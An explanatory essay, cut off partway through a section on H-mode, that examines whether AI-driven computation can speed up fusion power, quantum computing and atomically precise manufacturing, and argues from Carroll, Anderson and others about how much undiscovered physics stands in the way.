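# Can AI speed up fusion, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and how much physics is left to discover?

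## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Many physicists think fusion power, atomically precise manufacturing and large-scale quantum computing are possible, but nobody has yet made them practical. A fusion power plant would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the Sun. Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects with each atom in a chosen place. A large quantum computer would use the quantum behaviour of matter to do certain calculations that ordinary computers cannot finish in any reasonable time. Research on all three goes back decades, and laboratories, companies and governments have more recently begun to apply artificial intelligence to them. In the United States, the White House (2025) created the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science, and directed officials to list national challenges in fields including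 fusion energy, quantum information science and advanced manufacturing.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the claim is that AI shortens parts of the work. In *AI ignites innovation in fusion*, ITER, the international project building the world's largest fusion machine in France, describes software that inspects welds, a chatbot that answers engineers' questions from a million documents, and fast learned models used in place of slow physics codes. The article concludes that fusion may still be far from lighting homes, but that with such tools it "might get there faster".

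The strong form of the claim is that none of the three technologies needs new physics, so enough computation would remove the main obstacle.

The premise has serious supporters. Kim Budil, who directs the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calls the physics of fusion "very straightforward" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Demystifying Nuclear Fusion*, and says the trick is creating the conditions. The theorist Scott Aaronson says that what remains in quantum computing is "merely this unbelievably complicated engineering problem", as quoted by the hardware company QuEra in *What One of Quantum Computing's Most Respected Theorists Says* (2026). Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of atomically precise manufacturing, bases the physical case for it on calculations in the 1992 book *Nanosystems*, and holds in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI has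 now cleared the way.

The conclusion tends to come from other people. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, said that the Genesis Mission would shorten discovery "from years to days or even hours", with fusion plasma among the examples, as Scientific American reported. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, has one ending in which fusion power and quantum computers become commonplace in 2029, soon after AI surpasses human ability. *5 discoveries that could redefine the 21st century*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Fierce Network, states the conclusion in its purest form. It says that none of several speculative technologies requires rewriting the laws of physics, and that "what we lack is the map".

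Budil's and Aaronson's remarks do not imply any of this. A problem can be pure engineering and still be extremely complicated. Getting from the weak form to the strong one also depends on how much of the work AI can speed up, which Duraisamy (2025) works through for aviation in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. If AI could speed up only 30% of the work, then even reducing the time for that part to zero would make the whole project only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. Computer designers call this rule Amdahl's law. To make a project ten times as fast, AI must be able to speed up work that takes at least 90% of the project's time. Duraisamy suspects that some of aviation's bottlenecks also apply to fusion, but does not estimate what share of fusion work AI could speed up. For nanotechnology, the research group Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, asks for an estimate of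 how much sooner it would arrive with a large number of AIs as able as people, and how much sooner if they worked a hundred times faster.

### Four kinds of obstacle

Whether the strong conclusion follows depends on what stands in the way, and obstacles come in at least four kinds.

An *unknown law* is a fundamental rule of nature that nobody has yet found. For example, an inventor in 1750 could not have designed a radio transmitter, however much they calculated with the physics of the day, because nobody knew the laws of electromagnetism.

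An *uncomputed consequence* is behaviour that follows from known laws but that nobody has managed to calculate. Nineteenth-century equations govern how milk swirls into coffee, for example, but predicting the pattern is very hard. Atoms are similar. The Schrödinger equation describes, in principle, any collection of electrons and nuclei, but Smidt (2026) points out in *Physics Is Different* that physicists can solve it exactly only for hydrogen, and that even helium, with two electrons, requires approximation. Some processes may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no way to predict their outcome without working through every step.

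Scientists use the same words for an unknown law and for a consequence of known laws that no one has computed, so the two are easy to confuse. In *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, an essay from Google DeepMind, Griffin, Wallace and Brown (2026) write that much of the physics underlying plasmas, "from fluid dynamics to electromagnetics", remains poorly understood. The basic equations of both subjects are more than a century old. The gap in physicists' knowledge is mostly about what those equations imply for a hot, turbulent gas in a magnetic field.

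An *unmeasured property* is a fact about a particular material or device that somebody has to find by testing it. A chemist can make a good guess at how a new house paint will look after ten winters, but the guess is not very reliable until some painted boards have stood outside.

*Engineering optimisation* is the search for better designs or control settings when the physical laws are already known. Similarly, a courier with forty parcels may know every street in town but still has to find a good order for the stops.

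More computation helps most directly with optimisation, and with uncomputed consequences where the calculation is feasible. It can reduce the number of materials tests needed and help researchers choose them better, but someone still has to run them. An AI might guess an unknown law, but only observation could confirm it. So even if the premise of the strong form is entirely true, it removes only one of the four kinds of obstacle. The conclusion also requires that computation can overcome the other three.

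### What a fusion plant has to do

Atomic nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide at high speed, which requires very high temperatures. At such temperatures, electrons break free of their nuclei and the fuel becomes a *plasma*. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, the reaction releases a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron carries four fifths of the energy out of the plasma, and a power plant would turn the resulting heat into electricity. The helium nucleus is charged, so it can stay in the plasma and keep it hot.

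Contact with a wall would cool the plasma and damage the wall. *Magnetic confinement* prevents this contact with a magnetic field. Charged particles spiral along field lines, so a field bent into a ring keeps them circulating inside the machine. The two main ring-shaped machines are the *tokamak*, whose field is symmetric around the ring and comes partly from a current in the plasma, and the *stellarator*, whose field is twisted and comes mainly from external coils with complex shapes. Both need a *plasma equilibrium*, a state in which magnetic force and plasma pressure balance everywhere. The main alternative to magnetic confinement uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so fast that it burns before it can fly apart.

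In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good the confinement must be, and *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) sets out the reasoning. The helium nuclei must supply at least as much heat as the plasma loses. Below about 50 million degrees they cannot, however good the confinement, because the plasma radiates heat away too quickly. Above that temperature, the balance depends on density and on the *energy confinement time*, a measure of how long heat stays in the plasma. Physicists often multiply density, temperature and confinement time to get the *triple product*. A plasma that keeps itself hot with no outside heating has reached *ignition*. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, in *Fusion product*, puts the triple product required for this at 3 × 10²¹, with density in particles per cubic metre, temperature in thousands of electronvolts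 (keV) and time in seconds.

A plasma at 15 keV (about 170 million degrees) with 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air, has to hold its heat for two seconds. At twice the density, one second is enough. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) stress in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that temperature can't be exchanged for density or time in the same way. Deuterium and tritium need roughly 10 to 30 keV, so an impressive triple product in a much colder plasma can mislead.

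Much of the difficulty lies in the confinement time. The University of Texas at Austin's *Lawson Criterion* defines it without specifying how the heat escapes. In a real tokamak, turbulence in the hundred-million-degree plasma carries away a good deal of that heat.

*Q* is fusion power divided by the heating power put into the plasma. At Q = 1 the two are equal; at ignition Q is infinite, since the outside heating is zero. A power plant needs a Q far above 1 because energy is lost both in heating the plasma and in generating electricity. Assuming round numbers, if the heaters deliver half of their electricity to the plasma, one megawatt of heating takes two megawatts of electricity. At Q = 4 the plasma gives off five megawatts of heat (four from fusion, plus the one put in). If the turbines turn 40% of that heat into electricity, they make two megawatts, just enough to run the heaters. At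 Q = 20 they make 8.4 megawatts, and the heaters still use two. Wurzel and Hsu judge that practical magnetic fusion probably needs a Q of about 20 or more, and laser fusion about 100. For laser fusion, this Q counts the laser energy that reaches the target, not the electricity that the lasers draw.

A fusion power plant needs more than a high Q. ITER lists four challenges common to fusion projects: materials that can withstand the neutrons, continuous operation, extreme heat on the walls, and the fuel cycle. Neutron damage is a clear example of an unmeasured property.

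### What a quantum computer has to do

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A *qubit* can be in a weighted combination of both, and a group of qubits can be in a weighted combination of every possible string of 0s and 1s. A quantum algorithm changes the weights so that paths to wrong answers cancel and paths to right ones reinforce each other. *Noise* is any unwanted disturbance of the weights, whether from contact with the surroundings, such as stray heat, or from an imperfect control pulse. It causes errors, and an algorithm with millions of steps will fail if an error occurs every thousand steps.

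*Error correction* deals with this by spreading the information of one *logical qubit* over many *physical qubits*. Repeated measurements of extra qubits show whether the neighbouring qubits are still correctly related, without revealing the stored information. A classical program, the *decoder*, uses these measurements to infer which errors have probably occurred. The *code distance* is the smallest number of physical errors that can go undetected. In the surface code, a widely used scheme that lays the qubits out on a grid, a distance-3 code can correct one error and a distance-7 code can correct three. Each logical qubit needs about twice the square of the distance in physical qubits, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *What Is the Surface Code?*, which is about 18 for distance 3 and 100 for distance 7.

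The additional qubits have errors of their own, so they help only if the physical error rate is below a critical value, the *error threshold*. A tutorial from the software project PennyLane compares this to bailing out a leaky boat, which works if the hole is small enough. Google Quantum AI and collaborators explain in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) that, below the threshold, the *logical error rate*, the rate at which the protected qubit still fails, drops exponentially as the code grows. Each increase of two in distance divides the logical error rate by roughly the ratio of the threshold to the physical error rate. For hardware at half the threshold, a thousandfold improvement over distance 3 takes ten such increases, to distance 23 and more than 1,000 physical qubits. Hardware at a tenth of the threshold needs three increases, to distance 9 and about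 160 qubits. Small gains in hardware quality, which optimisation might find, can therefore greatly reduce the number of qubits needed. Better codes also help, by raising the threshold itself. Aaronson, in *What's taking so long, Mr. Babbage?*, hoped that improvements in hardware and codes would "meet in the middle".

This reasoning assumes that errors on different qubits are largely independent, which the mathematician Gil Kalai doubts. In *Scott Aaronson's View of my View About Quantum Computing* (2026), he stands by his twenty-year-old conjectures that noise is correlated in a way that would be a major obstacle to quantum computers. If he is right, the obstacle is an unknown law, or something close to one, and the premise of the strong form is false for quantum computing.

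### Three things called nanotechnology

"Nanotechnology" covers methods with very little in common. *Chip lithography* projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps then etch the pattern into the material beneath. It makes billions of tiny features at once, but each feature contains many atoms, and the process doesn't control where individual atoms go.

*Self-assembly* uses molecules that form structures on their own. A protein chain folds into a shape set by the order of its links, and strands of DNA stick together where their sequences match. The designer chooses the sequence, and random thermal motion brings the parts together. The products can be exact to the atom, and a test tube holds trillions of them, but the designer can use only materials that assemble this way, usually in water.

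Placing atoms with a *probe* is the most literal version. A needle with an extremely fine tip moves single atoms across a surface to chosen spots. The difficulty is speed, since assembling a gram of carbon at one atom per second would take more than a million billion years. Atomically precise manufacturing in Drexler's sense would need to place atoms as selectively as a probe does while producing roughly as much material as chemistry does. Success in lithography or protein design is at best indirect evidence that one method can do both.

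### What "computation-heavy" AI does

The strong form is about *computation-heavy* systems, whose results come from large amounts of search, simulation or training. A chatbot that searches ITER's documents is useful, but it isn't this kind of system. The World Economic Forum's *How AI will help get fusion from lab to grid* (2025) gives an example that is: a plasma simulator, TORAX, paired with a search program that tries vast numbers of operating scenarios and looks for the most efficient.

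*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. For a tokamak, the program reads the sensors, sets the magnets, and gets a score for how close the plasma came to the desired shape or how evenly its heat spread. It then adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely, and repeats this many times. The training usually takes place in a simulator, because time on a real machine is scarce and a bad action can damage it.

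A *surrogate model* is a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation. Griffin and colleagues describe running the original code many times with different inputs, then training a model to predict the outputs. This can save a lot of time, since a detailed plasma simulation may take weeks on a supercomputer. The surrogate also reproduces the original's errors. Smidt notes that models for materials are only as trustworthy as the assumptions in the calculations used to train them.

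### What the evidence can settle

Arguments from physics and computer science can show that a machine is impossible or that no known law forbids it, but not when it could be built or what it would cost. Calculation alone can show only that a design performs well in a model. Griffin and colleagues observe that when a later experiment disagrees with the model, it is often unclear which is wrong.

An experiment on a real machine is better evidence, but only for that machine and the conditions of the test. Most fusion researchers share about ten leading facilities, none of them a power plant, so even a clear success there doesn't show that the method would work in a power plant. Commercial use, as with AI that arranges the circuits on computer chips, shows that a company found a method worth adopting. Measuring how much better the method is than the alternatives requires a fair comparison that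 outsiders can check.

The time that past experiments and construction took is a realistic guide to how long such work will take, but a poor one for the parts that AI changes. Forecasts show what informed people expect, but agreement among forecasters is weak evidence when they have all read the same things.

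## How much fundamental physics is left to discover

In 1929 the British physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the physical laws behind all of chemistry and much of physics were "completely known". He thought the only difficulty was that the equations were far too complicated to solve, so physicists needed good approximations. Nobody had yet discovered the neutron, and quarks and the Higgs boson were decades away, but none of those discoveries changed the equation that chemists use. Dirac's remark would not have been true of fusion, because physicists in 1929 knew almost nothing about the forces inside a nucleus.

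A claim that the laws are complete therefore needs a boundary, and the most careful modern version has one. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life, in which he includes biology, chemistry and technology. ("Supervenes" means that nothing in the everyday world could differ unless something in the underlying physics also differed.) If his argument is sound and covers fusion, quantum computing and atomically precise manufacturing, then the premise of the strong form is true.

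### The Core Theory

These laws are known as the *Core Theory*, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity. Its matter particles are electrons, neutrinos, the quarks that make up protons and neutrons, and some similar but heavier particles. Its forces are electromagnetism, gravity, the strong force that binds nuclei and the weak force behind some kinds of radioactivity. The Higgs field gives many of the particles their mass. As far as anyone can tell, a fusion plasma, a qubit and a diamond tool tip contain nothing else.

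In *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek notes that experiments have tested these equations far more accurately, and under more extreme conditions, than chemistry or engineering requires. He expects physicists to supplement the Core Theory but not to discard it. Well-tested equations could still be missing something, but Carroll mainly argues that the missing parts can't matter at everyday energies.

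In *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, Steven Weinberg argues that any quantum theory will very likely look like a quantum field theory at low enough energies, provided that it respects relativity and that distant experiments don't affect each other's results. In a quantum field theory, particles are ripples in fields that fill space. Weinberg's argument would hold even if the final theory of nature were something quite different, such as string theory.

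An *effective field theory* describes what happens below some energy without requiring knowledge of what happens above it. Enrico Fermi developed one in the 1930s for beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton. His theory worked well, although physicists did not find the heavy particle responsible, the W boson, until 1983. At low energies, a single number that they could measure described the W's whole influence. Carroll argues that because an effective theory specifies the range of energies in which it applies, physicists can expect it to keep working in that range once experiments have confirmed it there, whatever they later find at higher energies.

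That leaves lighter particles that nobody has noticed. Carroll uses *crossing symmetry*, a rule that connects the rates of related reactions. If an unknown particle bounces off electrons often enough to affect ordinary matter, then the same interaction, with the incoming and outgoing particles rearranged, lets an electron and its antiparticle annihilate and create a pair of the unknown particles. Physicists have collided electrons with their antiparticles for decades, at energies high enough to make pairs of particles with masses up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV) each. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it accelerates through one volt. Physicists would have seen these collisions produce the new particles. A particle could have escaped detection by being too heavy to produce, by interacting too weakly, or by decaying so fast that ordinary matter never contains any.

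### How large could the corrections be?

When two electrons scatter, they exchange a photon with a strength proportional to e²/E², where e is the electron's charge and E is the energy scale of the collision. If they can also exchange an unknown particle with mass L, in energy units, and coupling strength g, that exchange contributes about g²/(L² + E²), which is nearly g²/L² when E is far below L. Dividing the second contribution by the first gives (g/e)² × (E/L)². If the new particle couples about as strongly as the photon, the correction is roughly (E/L)².

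For L, a reasonable round figure is 1 TeV, or 10¹² eV, an energy that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva routinely exceeds.

| System | Typical energy | (E/L)² for L = 1 TeV |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting qubit | 0.00002 eV | 4 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Chemical bond | 4 eV | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| Particle in a fusion plasma | 10,000 eV | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Deuterium-tritium reaction | 17.6 million eV | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

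With Carroll's more cautious boundary of 10¹¹ eV, every correction is a hundred times larger, and the last one is 3 × 10⁻⁸. Nobody knows the rate of the deuterium-tritium reaction to better than about one part in a thousand, so neither correction would affect the design of a power plant. Engineers also take the reaction rate from laboratory measurements rather than from theory, and those measurements already include the effect of any unknown particle.

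The estimate compares a new effect with a larger, known one, but a very weak effect can still matter if nothing else produces the same result. Tritium, a fusion fuel, is an example. It decays only through the weak force, with a half-life of about 12 years, so there is almost none in nature and a power plant would have to make its own. The weak force is weak at these energies because the W boson is so heavy, at about 0.08 TeV. Rates of this kind fall with the fourth power of the mass, so a similar decay through a 1 TeV particle with the same coupling strength would be about 25,000 times slower. Its half-life would be some 300,000 years, too long for a plant operator to notice the decay.

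The formula does not apply to light particles, since L is then no longer large compared with E. The axion, which physicists have proposed but not found, might weigh far less than one electronvolt. Such a particle could have escaped detection only if its coupling is weak, and several kinds of experiment limit the coupling's strength. Sensitive balances would have detected a new force on ordinary matter as strong as gravity at distances above roughly a tenth of a millimetre. The electric repulsion between two deuterium nuclei is more than 10³⁵ times as strong as their gravitational attraction. At atomic distances the limits on a new force are much looser, but still far below the strength of electric forces.

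Another test comes from old stars that burn helium in cores at around 100 million degrees, close to the temperature of a tokamak plasma. If light particles could carry a noticeable amount of heat out of a tokamak, they would also carry heat out of these stars, which would burn out sooner than astronomers observe.

Carroll's argument also depends on quantum mechanics being correct, and a few sceptics doubt that it holds for large quantum computers. This assumption is the most relevant one here because the energy estimate does not test it.

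### What is still unknown

The Core Theory is certainly incomplete. Galaxies move as if the universe held about five times as much *dark matter* as ordinary matter, and nobody knows what dark matter is. Near Earth, its density is roughly the mass of one hydrogen atom in every two or three cubic centimetres. The plasma in a tokamak is more than a hundred trillion times denser than the dark matter passing through it. Dark matter might occasionally disturb a qubit, and some physicists use qubits to look for it, but cosmic rays and ordinary radioactivity are a much bigger problem for qubits.

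*Quantum gravity* is the most prestigious of the open problems and probably the least important in practice. General relativity and quantum mechanics conflict at extremely high energies, near 10²⁸ eV, but work together well at ordinary energies. *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory* (2022), a review, argues that gravity can be treated as an effective theory like the other forces, with quantum corrections so small that it is "the best perturbative theory ever". If the conflict arises at 10²⁸ eV, the correction to a deuterium-tritium reaction is about 10⁻⁴².

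In the original Standard Model, *neutrinos* have no mass. Experiments have since shown that they have some, but physicists do not know where it comes from. The deuterium-tritium reaction produces no neutrinos, but tritium's decay does, and physicists study that decay to try to measure the neutrino's mass. They have found that it is less than a millionth of the electron's, far too small to affect a fuel supply.

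Finally, the Big Bang should have made equal amounts of matter and antimatter, which would have annihilated each other, yet plenty of matter is left. Explaining this *matter-antimatter imbalance* probably requires processes that were common in the very early universe and are extremely rare now. None of the three technologies depends on these processes, although a machine that could turn matter into antimatter would be an excellent energy source.

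So the premise is largely right. The answers to these four questions might one day make some other technology possible, but there is no good reason to think that fusion or atomically precise manufacturing depends on them. The same goes for quantum computing, as long as quantum mechanics holds.

### Knowing the laws without knowing what follows

Philip Anderson, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the behaviour of electrons in solids, accepted the premise long before Carroll wrote, but thought people drew the wrong conclusion from it. *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) distinguishes *reductionism*, the idea that everything obeys the same simple laws, from the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who knew those laws could use them to work out the rest of the universe. Anderson fully accepts reductionism but denies that it implies the constructionist hypothesis.

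One of Anderson's examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to slip through the base, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a heavier molecule of the same shape, flips at a tenth of that rate, and nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride flip. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, has a left-handed and a right-handed form, and one never turns into the other. The same law, which is symmetric between left and right, applies to all these molecules, but as they get larger the symmetry stops being useful for predicting what they do. At some point a chemist needs new concepts, such as a fixed shape.

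In Scientific American's *Philip Anderson, Gruff Guru of Physics and Complexity Research, Dies*, Anderson also complains that particle physicists in the 1960s looked down on other physics as "just engineering". *More Is Different* quotes the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who called the search for new laws "intensive" research and explaining phenomena with known laws "extensive" research. Weisskopf put plasma physics in the second group. Anderson then describes a leading materials scientist who seemed to equate extensive research with designing devices. The strong form of the claim about AI could lead people to equate them too.

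In *The Theory of Everything*, Laughlin and Pines write down the Schrödinger equation for electrons and nuclei and call it, for practical purposes, the theory of everything for the everyday world. They then argue that knowing it tells us nothing about many important things. If storing the state of one particle takes N numbers, storing the state of k particles takes Nᵏ. With N = 100, ten particles need 10²⁰ numbers. They conclude that no computer will ever solve the equation accurately for many more than ten particles. Physicists use approximations for larger systems, but Laughlin and Pines argue that these are least reliable where physicists most need them, when experiments are scarce and the behaviour is new.

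Laughlin and Pines also argue that some behaviour does not depend on the details at all. Every ordinary crystal carries sound, whatever its atoms are, because its atoms sit in a regular pattern. They call such a state a "protectorate", and say that a person with only the equation could not work out its rules without experiments.

Both sides use superconductivity as their main example. Some metals lose all electrical resistance when very cold. Anderson points out that physicists took 30 years to explain this after they had every law they needed. More thinking might have shortened the wait, but experiments mattered too. In 1950 physicists found that heavier isotopes of the same metal become superconducting at lower temperatures, an important clue that vibrations of the atoms were involved.

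In 1986 researchers discovered superconductivity in *cuprates*, a family of copper compounds, some of which superconduct above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. The existing theory of superconductivity did not explain how they do this. Laughlin and Pines wrote in 2000 that no problem in physics at the time had received more attention with less concrete success, and that deduction from the basic equation probably could not solve it even in principle.

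However, engineers learned by trial and error to turn cuprates into long tapes without waiting for an explanation, and several fusion companies now wind their magnets from these tapes. People can use a material without a theory of how it works, but the lack of a theory makes it hard to calculate which material would be better, so the search depends on testing. Quantum computing depends even more on this kind of physics. Many quantum processors use qubits built around *Josephson junctions*, thin barriers between two superconductors, and Anderson doubts that Brian Josephson would have discovered the effect behind these junctions without first understanding superconductivity as a collective state.

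Carroll can accept nearly all of this. His claim is only about the underlying laws, and a person can know the rules of chess without knowing how to win. It would fail only if electrons disobeyed the Core Theory when they were part of a large object. Neither Anderson nor Laughlin and Pines give an example of this. Protectorates make Carroll's claim more plausible, because if a crystal's behaviour hardly depends on the properties of its atoms, it is even less likely to depend on quantum gravity. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* (Castellani, 2000) similarly describes the Standard Model as the low-energy limit of a deeper theory, which may not be a field theory.

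The disagreement is about what a very large amount of computation could do. Laughlin and Pines's strongest statement is that no deductive link connects the equation to some of its consequences. That is hard to defend if the equation is correct, since real cuprates presumably follow it. Their more modest claim, that people find such rules by going back and forth between theory and experiment, fits the history very well and is enough to block the strong form, which needs computation to do most of that work alone. Laughlin also has doubts about the technologies themselves. Physics Today's review of his later book, *A Different Universe*, mentions swipes at both quantum computing and nanotechnology.

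### Earlier claims that physics was nearly finished

In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles, and that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place. Within three years physicists discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and quantum theory and relativity followed soon after. In 1980 Stephen Hawking suggested that a complete theory might arrive by the end of the century, but it did not.

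This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that all of physics is almost complete. It is weaker evidence against Carroll, who doesn't claim that. Michelson's physics could not explain everyday facts, such as why hot iron glows red before it glows white or why the Sun had not burned out. It also gave no estimate of where it would break down. The Core Theory has no comparable failure at everyday energies, and its equations do give such an estimate. A surprise is still possible, but it would have to overturn quantum mechanics, relativity or the idea that distant events are independent, in conditions where physicists have tested all three for decades.

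### AI and the search for new laws

Theorists looking for undiscovered laws of physics now have far more help with calculation than they did a year ago. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and colleagues collected 50 research problems whose solutions had never been published, each about a day's work for a leading expert. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under three dollars each, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Its score initially appeared to be nearly 90%, but several of the human answers turned out to contain mistakes.

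AI has also done longer calculations. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (Matt von Hippel, 2026) describes a public challenge to compute a particle-scattering formula to nine "loops", or successive levels of correction, in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Anthropic's Claude did it within about a month. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), on the blog 4gravitons, von Hippel puts the cost at about $1,000 and points out that there was a clear recipe to follow. Another group got most of the same result at around the same time with much less AI.

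The most famous result of this kind concerns Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical basis for the strong and weak forces. Physicists had used it successfully for half a century without a proof that it is mathematically consistent. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved that the pure form of the theory exists in four dimensions, and Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, confirmed the result. According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, critics disputed OpenAI's claim that this type of existence proof counts as half of the million-dollar prize problem. Physicists were fairly calm about the result because accelerator experiments had convinced them decades earlier that the theory was right.

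Claude also solved two problems about black holes in model universes that do not describe our own. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) connects these problems to the search for quantum gravity. The first was whether a certain model universe changes abruptly or gradually from hot gas to a black hole as it warms. Physicists had listed the necessary calculations in 2003, but these were so tedious that nobody had finished them. Several copies of Claude worked through each step separately, compared results and found that the change is abrupt. The second was to find an exact upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a universe with two dimensions of space.

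All of these problems had clear rules and an answer that someone could check. A proposed law of nature is harder to check, because a theory can be consistent and still be wrong. On 25 November 2026, a Stanford physicist published a proposed quantum theory of gravity, developed with GPT-6 Astra. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) used a group of Claude agents to compare the proposal with 21 known obstacles to theories of this type. The agents found that it overcame one, sidestepped seven, relied on assumptions to get past six and did not mention the other seven. Oppenheim, who works on a rival approach, did not check every detail of the comparison but knows the field well enough to reject the paper's main claims. Oppenheim also expects more false alarms, because physics has no equivalent of Lean.

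A proposal that passed all 21 tests would still need evidence from nature. String theory alone allows something like 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes. According to Huxiu, physicists would need a collider about 10¹⁵ times as powerful as the LHC, with a radius of hundreds of light years, to observe quantum gravity directly. *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) concludes that an experimental answer is "likely beyond reach", and more computing power does not change that.

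However, computation can help physicists learn more from the data they already have. For about twenty years, measurements of the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, disagreed slightly with the Core Theory's prediction, and many physicists hoped that an unknown particle was the cause. Better supercomputer calculations have since brought the prediction close to the measurement, so the disagreement seems to have come from an inaccurate calculation rather than an unknown law of physics.

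AI also helps collect new data. The LHC produces up to 30 million collisions a second, far too many to store, and according to Smidt, learned classifiers help decide within microseconds which to keep. At LIGO, which detects ripples in space from colliding black holes, researchers used AI to search possible detector layouts and found dozens that should be more sensitive than current plans for next-generation detectors. None of these layouts has been built yet, and Smidt mentions cost and engineering as obstacles.

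## What is still unknown in fusion and quantum computing

The open questions listed by people building fusion machines and quantum computers mostly support the view that physicists already have the laws these machines depend on. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts and designing a power plant, ARC, to follow it. In the company's *Four CFS physicists answer your burning questions about our ARC power plant*, the physicist Jon Hillesheim names the big unknowns of tokamak physics: how sudden losses of the plasma behave at high current, and how to handle the escaping heat at high power. Both questions are about what known laws imply.

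The table sorts the main open questions in the two fields. Several are of more than one kind.

| Open question | Kind of obstacle | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion: how fast turbulence carries heat away | Uncomputed consequence | Better simulations, checked on larger machines |
| Fusion: sudden loss of the plasma | Uncomputed consequence | Tests at currents near 10 million amperes |
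| Fusion: a plasma that mostly heats itself | Uncomputed consequence | A machine with Q of 5 or more |
| Fusion: heat reaching the walls | Uncomputed consequence, engineering optimisation | Tests at a power plant's heat loads |
| Fusion: neutron damage | Unmeasured property | Long exposure of real materials |
| Fusion: making tritium | Unmeasured property, engineering optimisation | A complete fuel system running for months |
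| Quantum: qubits that drift | Unmeasured property, engineering optimisation | Cleaner materials, better control |
| Quantum: bursts of errors across a chip | Unmeasured property | Long runs on large chips |
| Quantum: wiring and control | Engineering optimisation | Building larger machines |
| Quantum: whether nature forbids large machines | Unknown law, if the sceptics are right | Long computations on many logical qubits |

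### Predicting how long a plasma stays hot

Designers of a new tokamak need to know its energy confinement time before they build it. Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation*, note that no first-principles theory of this quantity is widely accepted. Designers therefore rely on *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to measurements from many existing machines. The simplest one that Butt and colleagues recommend is, apart from a constant and a correction for the wall material,

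τ ∝ I¹·³¹ × R¹·⁰⁵ / P⁰·⁴⁹

where τ is the confinement time, I the current in the plasma, R the radius of the ring and P the heating power. Doubling the current makes the plasma hold its heat about 2.5 times as long. Doubling the heating power shortens the time by almost 30%, which is unfortunate, since the point of the heating is to make the plasma hotter.

A formula like this is fitted to data from old machines and may fail for a new one. Butt and colleagues tested this by ordering the tokamaks by start date and checking how well a formula fitted to the earlier machines would have predicted the next. The typical error was smallest for formulas with three variables. Those with more variables matched the old data better but predicted the new machine worse.

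SPARC's predicted confinement time depends heavily on the choice of law. The standard formula, from 1998, gives 0.77 seconds, the three-variable law 0.68, and a four-variable version 0.58. A law fitted only to machines with metal walls, which a power plant will probably need, gives 0.52 seconds and halves the predicted triple product. It is based on only a few machines of similar size, so it may not hold for others.

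*High Fidelity Predictions of Performance in SPARC, ARC, and ITER* (Howard) reports more than 20 detailed turbulence simulations, which graphics chips and machine learning made feasible. The simulations suggest that all three machines may hold heat less well than the standard law predicts, because their plasmas are very "stiff". Wagner (2017) explains in *The history of research into improved confinement regimes* that turbulence in a stiff plasma carries little heat until the temperature falls steeply enough from the centre to the edge. Beyond that threshold, the losses rise very fast, so extra heating mostly produces more turbulence and hardly changes the temperature slope. The temperature at the centre therefore depends on the temperature near the edge.

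The edge of the plasma is hard to predict, which makes a power plant's output uncertain. Howard, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, in *Performance and Transport in the ARC Tokamak*, expect ARC to produce between 900 and 1,300 megawatts of fusion power. Reasonable changes to the assumptions about the edge, or to the turbulence model, can shift the result by up to 600 megawatts. If turbines turn 40% of the heat into electricity, that shift would change the electrical output by 240 megawatts, compared with the 400 megawatts CFS plans to sell. *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* (2026) reports that more detailed models generally predict lower fusion power.

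### How H-mode turned up

The standard law describes plasmas in *H-mode*, short for high confinement, and nobody had predicted that H-mode existed.

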